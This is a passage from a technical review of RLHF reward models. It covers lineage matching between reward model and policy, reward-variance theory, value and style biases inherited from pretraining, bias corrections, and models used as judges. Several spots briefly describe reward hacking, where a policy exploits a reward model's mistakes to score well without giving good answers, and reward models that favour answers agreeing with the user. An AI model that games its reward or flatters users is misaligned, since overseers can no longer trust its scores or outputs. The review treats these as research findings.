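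| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both sets | 2 | 71.9–72.9 | 55.7–56.4 | 54.5–55.8 |
| Tülu 3 SFT, deliberately bad | Tülu 3 | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

Accuracy matters at the bottom of the range. Malik and colleagues made deliberately bad reward models by flipping preference labels, and the policy trained with the worst of them scored only 38.0. But among the nine good reward models in the first three rows, accuracy made no visible difference. Their benchmark scores span 19 points, while the scores of the resulting policies span 1.2. The best policy, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.6 on RewardBench 2.

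Reward models started from Llama Instruct trained weaker policies than their benchmark scores would suggest. One scored 69.4 on the benchmark but brought the policy to only 56.4, the same as a deliberately bad reward model that scored 42.0. Two comparisons nearly isolate the effect of the starting checkpoint, because the learning rate, number of passes and preference data all match. On the Tülu 3 pairs, the policy reached 56.4 with the Llama Instruct start, against 59.5 and 60.3 in two runs from Tülu 3 SFT. On both sets together, it reached 54.5 and 55.8 with Llama Instruct, against 60.4 with Tülu 3 SFT. Runs with identical settings differed by only 0.8 points for Tülu and 1.3 for Llama Instruct, so losses of 3 to 6 points are hard to attribute to chance.

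Anyone who chose by the original RewardBench instead of RewardBench 2 would also have picked the wrong reward models. On the original, the three Llama Instruct reward models scored between 88.6 and 89.3, while the nine good ones from the policy's lineage scored between 76.2 and 85.9.

### What the runs separate

Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. Tülu 3 and Llama Instruct share a base model, so the mismatch must come from what Meta and the Allen Institute did after pretraining. This makes the result more surprising than a failure between Llama and Qwen, for example, would have been.

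The runs are much less informative about training stages. With both preference sets, reward models that started from the final Tülu 3 checkpoint (after RLVR) brought the policy to 59.8 and 59.9, and the one from the SFT checkpoint brought it to 60.4, a difference within the noise. These scores suggest that a reward model needn't start from exactly the same checkpoint as the policy, since the policy started from SFT and the RLVR reward models worked about as well. Nobody tried a reward model from the DPO checkpoint.

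The most useful missing run would train a policy with a reward model built from the Llama base model, which has neither chat model's post-training. If the policy scored around 60, Meta's post-training would be the obstacle. If it scored only 55 or 56, Tülu's post-training would be supplying something the reward model needs. The existing experiments show that tuning on another developer's recipe can hurt, but they don't directly test whether instruction tuning helps a reward model train policies.

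Preference data matter too. The two reward models trained only on Skywork's pairs started from the policy's own checkpoint, but the policies trained with them scored just 57.0 and 58.5. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the reward models' training prompts and the PPO prompts. The Tülu 3 pairs also include answers written by Tülu 3 SFT, so reward models trained on them had already been exposed to this policy's writing. However, the Skywork-only reward models were also worse at picking the best of 16 answers than their benchmark scores would predict, so they may be worse at these tasks than RewardBench 2 suggests. That explanation doesn't work for the Llama Instruct reward models, which were the best at picking answers.

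Alternatively, the PPO settings may have suited one group better. A reward model with narrower gaps between its scores needs a weaker drift penalty to have the same effect on the policy. Malik and colleagues checked this by lowering the penalty coefficient β from 0.05 to 0.0325 for the mismatched reward models, and the difference between the groups remained. But a 35% reduction would make up for only a modest difference in the spread of scores.

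### How two equally accurate reward models can differ

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a theory of why accuracy is not enough. It rests on reward variance, which is how much a reward model's scores vary across the answers that a particular policy is likely to write to a prompt:

reward variance = average of (score − mean score)²

Suppose a policy answers a question with a good, a fair or a poor answer, each a third of the time, and almost never writes gibberish. Two reward models score the possible answers like this:

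| Answer | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fair | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Poor | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Gibberish | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A and B both rank every pair correctly, so both would get 100% on a benchmark and would pick the same answer every time in best-of-N sampling. Both also use the full range from 0 to 1, but B uses nearly all of it to separate gibberish from everything else, which is no help with a policy that doesn't write gibberish. For this policy, A's scores have a mean of 0.60 and a variance of 0.107, while B's have a mean of 0.98 and a variance of 0.00027, which is about 400 times smaller.

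In the simplest policy, where each answer has its own adjustable weight, the initial push towards an answer is its probability multiplied by how far its score exceeds the mean. For the good answer, that is ⅓ × 0.40 = 0.133 with A and ⅓ × 0.02 = 0.007 with B. Although B ranks the answers perfectly, its initial push towards the good answer is 20 times weaker than A's.

More training wouldn't entirely fix this, because of the drift penalty. In the policy that maximises the PPO objective, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(score ÷ β), a standard formula that *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* also uses. With β at 0.05, A would eventually raise the good answer's probability from 33% to over 99.9%, while B would stop at 47%.

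B becomes more effective than A when the same two reward models train a much worse policy, one that writes poor answers half the time and gibberish the other half. A gives the poor answers 0.20 and the gibberish 0, for a variance of 0.01, while B gives them 0.96 and 0, for a variance of 0.23.

Razin and colleagues prove general versions of these points. The time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −⅓, so a 400-fold drop in variance raises this minimum about sevenfold. For any starting policy, they show that there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly and a reward model that gets almost every pair wrong but trains it quickly. The inaccurate model gives a very high score to a single good answer and misranks nearly everything else. They also prove that the better of two reward models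 can depend on the starting policy. The proofs assume exact gradients and very small training steps, and the last two results also assume the simple kind of policy described above.

A reward model as inaccurate as the one in the proof would be a bad choice in practice. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy still protects against reward hacking, in which the policy finds answers that score well but aren't good. Their argument concerns how fast a policy improves early in training, which matters because developers usually stop after a few passes through the prompts.

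### Testing the theory on language models

To test this, Razin and colleagues needed to know the true quality of every answer, so they used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, in place of human judgement. They instruction-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and trained five reward models from that checkpoint. The share of preference data made up of the policy's own answers varied across the five, from none to all. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores squeezed together, so that it had perfect accuracy but little variance. They put all the scores on a common scale before training the policy.

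The squeezed reward model improved the policy much more slowly than the imperfect ones did. For the first couple of passes, training on an imperfect reward model even worked better than training on ArmoRM's own scores, which the experiment treated as the true reward. After one pass, reward variance correlated with the true improvement at 0.83, while accuracy on other models' answers correlated with it at −0.51. A combination of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but ineffective, so the negative correlation shouldn't be taken as typical.

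The experiment also gives a reason to match the training data to the policy. The reward model trained entirely on the policy's own answers had twice the variance of the one trained on none of them (0.63 against 0.31). It ranked the policy's answers more accurately (66% against 59%) but other models' answers less accurately (63% against 76%). An ordinary benchmark consists mostly of other models' answers, so it would have favoured the wrong reward model.

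In another experiment, they trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model varied from policy to policy. High variance didn't guarantee a better policy either. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the biggest rise in its own scores, but this didn't carry over to true quality.

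This theory could explain why the Llama Instruct reward models failed. If they ranked Tülu's answers correctly but gave them nearly equal scores, they would be excellent at best-of-N sampling and weak in PPO, which is the observed pattern. But Malik and colleagues didn't measure reward variance, and the theory doesn't imply that a shared lineage raises it. Reward hacking would fit the same results. The scores during PPO could distinguish the two explanations, since they should rise slowly if low variance is the problem and quickly if the policy is exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

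A related explanation is that reward models become less reliable as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the SFT model's answers is biased after the first policy update, and that even unlimited data of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Because this affects reward models from every starting checkpoint, it could explain the lineage result only if reward models from the policy's own lineage score the new answers more accurately, which is untested.

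### Later evidence on matching

There seems to be no direct replication of the lineage result. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* comes closest. It reports PPO runs that trained four chat models, with several existing reward models as baselines for the paper's own. The table shows each policy's average gain in points across 20 test sets.

| Reward model | InternLM3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
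|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Reward 7B | +1.3 | +0.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| InternLM2-Reward 20B | +1.6 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork 8B (from Llama 3.1) | +1.4 | +1.9 | +2.1 | +1.6 |
| Skywork 27B (from Gemma 2) | +1.9 | +2.1 | +2.9 | +2.2 |

Skywork's 8B reward model produced a slightly smaller gain on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares its lineage, than on Qwen2.5 7B, and the Gemma-based reward model did slightly better than it on all four policies. This suggests that lineage is not decisive. The two InternLM reward models did produce their largest gains on the InternLM policy, which hints at an advantage from shared lineage, although that policy is from a newer generation. Among the existing reward models compared, a 72-billion-parameter model produced the largest gains for every policy, so size and data may outweigh any effect of lineage. The comparison was not designed to test lineage,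 and these policies had already finished post-training, which left them less room to improve than Tülu 3 SFT had. Still, the results make it look unlikely that reward models generally fail in PPO when their lineage differs from the policy's.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators* also compares two reward models, with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, that predicted preferences about equally well. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the larger one produced a policy 3.6 points better than training it with the smaller one, but the gap was only about 0.6 points for InternLM3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

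*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) argues against matching model families at all. Its method rewards the policy's answer according to the probability a second language model assigns to it. The paper argues that a second model from the same family can only reinforce answers to which the policy already assigns high probability, while one from another family adds independent information. This may not apply to reward models, which get new information from preference data whatever their family.

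The weaker claim, that accuracy is a poor guide to PPO results, has held up better. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's true improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much worse predictor than accuracy on the prompts used for training.

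Shang and colleagues also explain how a mistake can help. Suppose the best answer deserves a score of 1, a mediocre one deserves 0.8 and all the others deserve −1, and the policy writes the mediocre answer far more often than the best one. Because of this, correct scores first push the policy towards the mediocre answer, where it can get stuck for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 pushes the policy straight towards the best one. Whether a mistake helps or hurts depends on what the policy tends to write, which no fixed benchmark can take into account. A version of accuracy that ignores mistakes unlikely to do harm usually predicted results better in their tests, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4.

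Two narrower studies had similar results. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' tastes, the rank correlations between scores on three benchmarks and PPO results were 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37. Best-of-N results were no easier to predict, so the 0.87 that Malik and colleagues found may not hold for more subjective tasks. *R-Align* (2026) studies graders that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Their verdicts' accuracy only weakly predicted RLHF results, but a score that also required sound reasons correlated with those results at 0.95 on one test set.

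The safest course for a developer is to follow Malik and colleagues' recommendation and train a checkpoint from the policy's own lineage with the data and settings of a high-scoring reward model. The resulting reward model is a few points less accurate on benchmarks than one trained from Llama Instruct, but in their runs this approach raised the policy's score by 3 to 6 points.

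## Which values and styles a reward model inherits

Many requests have several reasonable answers, and accuracy benchmarks reveal little about how a reward model would score them. If a user asks for the greatest thing ever in one word, "love" and "freedom" are both reasonable. The reward model will still score one of them higher, and a policy trained on those scores will give that answer more often. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Brian Christian and colleagues found that which answer scores higher depends partly on the family of language models the reward model started from.

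### Scoring every one-word answer

Their method, exhaustive token search, comes from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), an earlier paper by most of the same researchers. They give a reward model a question, try every token in its vocabulary as the whole answer, and rank the tokens by score. A complete search of longer answers would be impractical, because the Llama and Gemma vocabularies share about 85,500 tokens, which can form more than 7 billion two-token answers.

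The earlier paper applied this search to ten high-ranking public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. The choice between Llama and Gemma accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently the models ranked tokens. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, but the Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom".

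To measure the difference, Christian and colleagues used word lists that psychologists compiled and validated. One list sorts words into agency, which concerns a person's own goals ("success", "ability", "freedom"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). The researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and compared how the ten reward models ranked the words.

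When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. This suggests that the reward models respond to what the words mean in context, because a model that favoured certain words regardless of the question would rank them highly both times.

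The two groups' average ranks differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the ranks followed a bell curve, a random draw from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

The preference is also relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

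A second word list covers five moral themes. On the question about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference on care clearly reversed on the question about the worst thing. For each of authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher on both questions, so these results are weaker evidence of a difference in values.

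The ten public models also differ in size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion, so this comparison can't fully separate the effect of model family from that of size.

### Tracing the difference to pretraining

If the reward models inherited this difference, the language models they started from should also have it. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns as answers to the same questions. Both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions had the same split between agency and communion, including the reversal on questions about the worst thing. The bias therefore predates post-training, and neither Google's nor Meta's post-training removed it.

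The F-statistic was somewhat larger for the instruction-tuned pair (58.3) than for the pretrained pair (43.2). This isn't good evidence that post-training widened the gap, because the study didn't test the change directly and used only one small model from each family.

The researchers also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. The formula is essentially the implicit score that DPO leaves behind, but neither model has to descend from the other:

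implicit reward = β × log(π₂ ÷ π₁) + a constant for each prompt

Here π₁ is the answer's probability under the first model and π₂ is its probability under the second. If Gemma is the first model and Llama is the second, the formula gives the reward that would turn Gemma's answers into Llama's.

Suppose Llama outputs "Freedom" 30% of the time and Gemma 10%. With β set to 1 and the constant omitted, the implicit reward for "Freedom" is log 3, or about 1.10. If Llama outputs "Love" 10% of the time and Gemma 40%, the reward for "Love" is about −1.39.

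The raw formula can give high scores to tokens that both models would almost never write. A junk token with a probability of one in a billion under Llama and one in 100 trillion under Gemma would score 11.5, far more than "Freedom". Christian and colleagues solved this by multiplying the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. In the example, "Freedom" then scores 0.22, "Love" scores −0.35 and the junk token scores almost zero.

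They tested this weighted score by training a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". When they compared the copy with the original, those words ranked as the top ten.

In the comparison between the small instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, "Freedom" had the highest score of all the shared tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. The researchers then compared 21 pairs of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pair, and the gap generally grew with model size. These comparisons used only one question. They also didn't include the pretrained versions, so the growth could come from either pretraining or post-training.

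### How much preference training removes

To control for size and training method, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained both with the same settings, for two passes through the same set of about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search.

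The gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the first saved checkpoint. It narrowed over the first four checkpoints as the models moved towards each other, then stabilized with more than half of the training left. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "accuracy".

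The researchers trained more reward models on 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback. The source of the data made little difference, but more data narrowed the remaining gap between Llama and Gemma, and about 100,000 pairs nearly closed it.

That number doesn't apply to other model families. In an exploratory run, a reward model trained from Qwen2.5 3B Instruct favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap from the others didn't narrow during training on the Skywork pairs and may have widened. The gap remained after training on the largest set.

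A large gap between Llama and Gemma also persisted in two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers kept the language model's original output layer and added a penalty to preserve its ability to generate text. That penalty may also have preserved its biases, but the models used different data too, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. They didn't test adjusting all the weights, which might remove more of the inherited bias. Their training curves also track answers to only one question. The results show that a bias can survive ordinary preference training, but they don't establish 100,000 pairs as a general threshold.

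*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) may explain why these biases last. The researchers tracked the stances that Llama 3 and Qwen3 models took on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. SFT changed the stances quickly, while preference optimization on a standard dataset usually changed them much less. The researchers attribute the smaller change to the preference pairs, in which the chosen and rejected answers often express nearly the same values. Preference optimization did change the stances when the researchers built pairs that clearly differed in values.

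Reward models learn from the same kind of pairs. If both answers to a question about immigration take the same position, the pair gives a reward model little information about which position to favour, so any preference the model started with can remain. This is an inference, since Bhatia and colleagues studied models that write answers, not reward models.

An experiment by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, also suggests that training on pairs preserves existing preferences. They used SFT to make copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model favor, to different degrees, the majority answers of Democrats or Republicans in opinion surveys. They then trained each copy on new mixtures of the two groups' answers. A second round of SFT on a roughly even mixture removed the preference from every copy. DPO on an even mixture barely changed the copies'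 preferences, and the most partisan copies lost theirs only when the data had a clear majority of opposing opinions.

Unlike DPO, standard reward model training doesn't keep the model close to its starting point, so a reward model might lose its old preferences more easily than these results suggest.

### Whether reward models favour their own family's writing

A reward model could also inherit a preference for a writing style. To test this, Malik and colleagues had eight language models answer 977 prompts and scored all the answers with their reward models. They converted the scores for each prompt into ranks because different reward models use different scales.

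Some of the eight models write better answers than others, so a Llama-based reward model that ranks Llama's answer first may be correct. The test was therefore whether it ranked Llama's answers higher than Tülu-based and Qwen-based reward models did. Each group slightly favoured text from its own starting model or lineage. Reward models trained on the Tülu 3 preference pairs, which include answers by Tülu 3 SFT, had an additional preference for Tülu text. But the preference for the starting model's text remained among reward models trained on the same preference data.

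Reward models built on Tülu 3 ranked Tülu text higher than those built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did. The two checkpoints share a base model, and the difference held within each preference dataset, so the likeliest source is their different post-training. Reward models therefore seem to inherit some stylistic preferences from post-training, though the effect is small.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured style differently and found no consistent preference for the starting model. They calculated how probable each of 4,800 answers by 24 language models was under each of ten instruction-tuned or chat models, adjusting for the answer's length in bytes. They then subtracted the median for the other nine models from each model's figure. A high result means the answer is unusually typical of that model's style, whichever model wrote it. Finally, they correlated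 these results with the scores from five reward models.

The table shows the correlations for four of the ten styles. A positive number means the reward model tends to give higher scores to text in that style. The margins of error are about 0.02 or 0.03.

| Reward model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct style | Qwen3 8B style | Qwen3 0.6B style | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
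| Malik and colleagues', from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.27 |
| Skywork V2, from Qwen3 8B | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Skywork V2, from Qwen3 0.6B | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.37 |
| OpenAssistant, from DeBERTa | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

The three Skywork models had the same preference training but started from different checkpoints. The one trained from Llama has the highest correlation with Llama's style, but it is only 0.02 higher than that of the one trained from Qwen3 8B. The one trained from Qwen3 0.6B gives slightly lower scores to text in Qwen3 0.6B's style.

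All five reward models had their highest correlation with the style of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which was not the starting checkpoint for any of them. The OpenAssistant model dates from 2023, before Qwen2.5 existed, so it can't have learned this preference from Qwen2.5's text. Answers typical of Qwen2.5 may also be better, or have a format people generally like. The measure can't rule this out because it doesn't control for answer quality.

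The effects are modest. Across the ten styles, the correlations averaged between 0.08 and 0.12 in absolute value, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in how a reward model ranks answers. The largest correlation was 0.37, which corresponds to about 14% of the variation.

The two studies are compatible because Malik and colleagues looked at which model wrote an answer, while Fein and colleagues looked at how probable the answer was under a model. An answer written by Llama can be just as probable under Qwen. Together, the studies suggest that any preference for the starting model's writing is weak enough that whether researchers find it depends on how they measure it.

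Studies of prompted judges also disagree about whether judges prefer their own writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds no detectable extra preference for it. Among the earlier studies it reviews, one tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. Another excluded the judges' own answers and still found that judges favoured text from their own model family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. A third found that judges give higher scores to predictable text whoever wrote it, which could look like a preference for their own.

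Different post-training doesn't necessarily remove a model's preference for its own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested two reasoning models built on Qwen2.5 32B, and both rated their own answers more favourably than the reference judgements did.

### Which biases a simple correction can reduce

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove biases from finished reward models. To correct for length, they fed a reward model pairs of short and long correct answers and recorded its internal state at the end of each one. The difference between the average states for long and short answers gives a direction in the model's internal space that represents length. They then removed the component along that direction from every internal state before it reached the scoring layer. This takes a few hundred labelled examples and doesn't require retraining.

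They tested the correction on school math problems. The table shows how often, in percent, each reward model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one. An unbiased reward model would do equally well whether the correct answer was concise or verbose.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
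| Malik and colleagues', from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork V2, from Qwen3 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Skywork V2, from Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| OpenAssistant, from DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |

The old OpenAssistant model favoured long answers so strongly that it seemed accurate when the correct answer was verbose. The newer models penalized verbose answers even when they were correct. Fein and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they curated their preference data to remove the usual bias towards length.

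This bias seems to depend more on preference training than on the starting checkpoint. Two of the reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but one lost 7.5 points to verbosity and the other lost 25. The three Skywork models had different starting checkpoints but the same preference training, and they lost between 7.5 and 13.9 points. Five models are too few to be sure, but a developer whose reward model has this bias should probably look at the preference data first.

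The same correction almost eliminated the penalty for expressing uncertainty. Without it, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by 9 to 31 points. The correction was less consistent for position bias, where a reward model's accuracy depends on whether the correct option comes first or last in a list. In multiple-choice mathematics, it greatly reduced this bias in the OpenAssistant model but made little difference in some of the newer models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% without any correction and between 69.3% and 70.1% with each of these corrections.

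Fein and colleagues class two other biases, agreement with the user and sensitivity to model style, as harder to correct. Their correction for agreement generally made reward models less likely to favor responses that agreed with the user, even when the user was right.

Their evidence on style is less convincing. They trained a simple classifier to detect style from a reward model's internal states, removed the direction it relied on, and trained a second classifier. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, performance fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62. For length, the second classifier scored 0.51–0.77, so removing a single direction worked about as well for style as for length. They may still be right that style is too closely tied to content for a simple correction, but this test doesn't show that.

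### Separating post-training from pretraining

Christian and colleagues' study shows that the difference between agency and communion already exists after pretraining. But they trained all their reward models from instruction-tuned checkpoints, so the study can't show how much instruction tuning or safety tuning changes a reward model's values.

A direct test would train four reward models on the same preference pairs, starting from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, and run the same token search on each. If the Llama and Gemma reward models differed as much when trained from the base versions as from the instruction-tuned ones, post-training would have little effect on the gap between the two families. The test should also compare the two reward models within each family, because post-training could shift both families in the same direction and leave the gap unchanged.

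No published study seems to have done this. Malik and colleagues trained suitable reward models from the base and Instruct versions of both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, but compared only their accuracy. Searching one-word answers with models like these would take much less compute than training them.

Researchers have made the equivalent comparison for models that write answers. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested how models choose between cultural norms and an individual's preferences, before and after instruction tuning. Llama shifted the most towards allowing individual preferences and Qwen shifted slightly the same way, while DeepSeek and Mistral shifted towards following norms. An average across families could therefore hide large effects of post-training. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) similarly compares Qwen2.5 32B's base and Instruct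 versions, but describes the comparison as exploratory because it covers only one family.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which studies irrational choices by language models, uses a more informative design. It tunes different pretrained models on the same instruction datasets and checks whether each bias follows the pretrained model or the dataset. Researchers could add a reward model training stage, and could isolate the effect of refusal training by including a version of each dataset without its safety examples.

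The choice of instruction data could well affect which values a reward model inherits. Bhatia and colleagues tuned the same Llama 3 3B base model on two datasets and asked the resulting models about immigration. With WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the share of neutral answers rose by 38 percentage points. With Alpaca, a set of synthetic tasks, it rose by only 1 point, while the share in favour of immigration rose by 15. The researchers think WildChat had this effect because its answers come from GPT-3.5, which tended to give neutral answers resembling refusals to such questions. Reward models built from these two checkpoints might therefore score opinions on immigration differently.

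## Post-trained models as direct judges, and how they treat refusals

Prompted judges depend heavily on their earlier tuning, so the good and bad effects of post-training should be easier to see in them than in reward models.

### Does more post-training make a better judge?

An early study, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), tuned the Llama 2 70B base model on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers, then had it score other answers out of 5. Its scores put 65.1% of pairs in the same order as people did. Adding 1,630 examples of judging to the tuning data raised this to 78.7%. The instruction-tuned model had written those examples itself, and the researchers kept the ones that agreed with human rankings, so the model could evidently already produce good judgements, but not reliably.

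The model then wrote answers to new prompts, scored them, and was trained with DPO on its own best and worst answers. Its judging accuracy rose to 80.4% after one round and 81.7% after two, although the new data contained few examples that looked like judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at following judging instructions. But these gains are small for a test set of 541 examples, and some could be noise. In the second round, the share of top-scored answers that people also ranked first fell from 44.3% to 43.2%.

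The wording of the prompt mattered more than any of this training. With a different five-point scale in the prompt, the same instruction-tuned model's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 26.6%. Accuracy so far below 50% probably means the model often gave both answers the same score.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a later criticism that this method trains the model to write better answers but not to judge them better, so the model's feedback stops being useful. A follow-up called Meta-Rewarding also has the model grade its own judgements, and trains it on those grades.

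### Chat models and reasoning models as starting points

Newer judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained such judges from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Instruct models and from Qwen models that DeepSeek had already trained on 800,000 examples, mostly of step-by-step reasoning. The Instruct models first learned from about 8,700 worked judgements by stronger models. Both kinds then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts.

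| Size | Start | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Instruct | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 73.9 |
| 7B | Reasoning | 80.1 | 72.4 | 55.1 | 69.2 |
| 14B | Instruct | 88.2 | 76.1 | 69.2 | 77.8 |
| 14B | Reasoning | 88.9 | 81.5 | 68.5 | 79.6 |
| 32B | Instruct | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| 32B | Reasoning | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |

At every size, starting from a reasoning model rather than an Instruct model gave better results on RM-Bench, which requires the most reasoning of the three benchmarks, and worse results on RMB. So reasoning training seems to help with some kinds of judging and hurt others, which the averages don't show. But only the Instruct models were trained on the worked judgements, which may explain part of the difference.

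In the same experiments, Qwen2.5 32B Instruct scored 85.8 on RewardBench with prompting alone and 91.4 after the full judge training. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored 92.5. A good chat model is therefore a usable judge without judge training, but a conventional reward model a quarter of its size can be more accurate.

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gain from judge training at a smaller scale. Prompted as a judge, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct agreed with human verdicts on 64.0% of a test set. Supervised training on GPT-4's judgements raised this to 73.6%, and reinforcement learning on the same collection raised it to 78.3%. DeepSeek R1, a far larger reasoning model, got 78.7% with no judge training. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that its judges, trained by reinforcement learning, beat models of the same size distilled from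 DeepSeek R1.

Reinforcement learning improves judges partly by making their output better formatted. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), judges with supervised training alone produced unusable output, such as endless repetition, 5–10% of the time. Reinforcement learning cut this to under 1%, and the paper attributes most of the improvement at that stage to better formatting. *FairJudge* (2026), which removed one training stage at a time, also found that supervised tuning supplied most of the judging ability, while DPO and reinforcement learning refined it. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) describes supervised tuning as teaching the judge to work step by step and DPO as teaching it to find errors, but illustrates this with a single worked example.

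These studies measure the effect of training a model to judge. They provide much less evidence about the effect of ordinary post-training, because they lack the comparison that would isolate it. *RM-R1* and *JudgeLRM* include no judge trained from a base model, and Yuan and colleagues didn't test their base model as a judge. No published study seems to compare the base, chat and reasoning versions of one model as judges. A fair comparison would give the base model worked examples in its prompt.

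### The grader that DPO leaves behind

A model trained with DPO can also grade answers by its implicit score, without any judging prompt. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested whether this score is as good as a separate reward model.

One study trained a conventional reward model and a DPO model from each of three instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. Both were trained on the same preference data, and the study repeated this for three datasets, with three random seeds each. It then tested both as graders on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on pairs from five other datasets.

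The separate reward model and the implicit score did equally well on the familiar data, where the reward model was ahead in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the reward model was ahead in 95% of the experiments, and the implicit score was 3 points less accurate on average and 7 points at worst. Lin and colleagues also changed only the prompts (from Reddit posts to news articles) or only the source of the answers, and the implicit score did worse in both cases. They suggest, citing earlier work, that this may be because learning to write preferred answers is harder than learning to recognize them.

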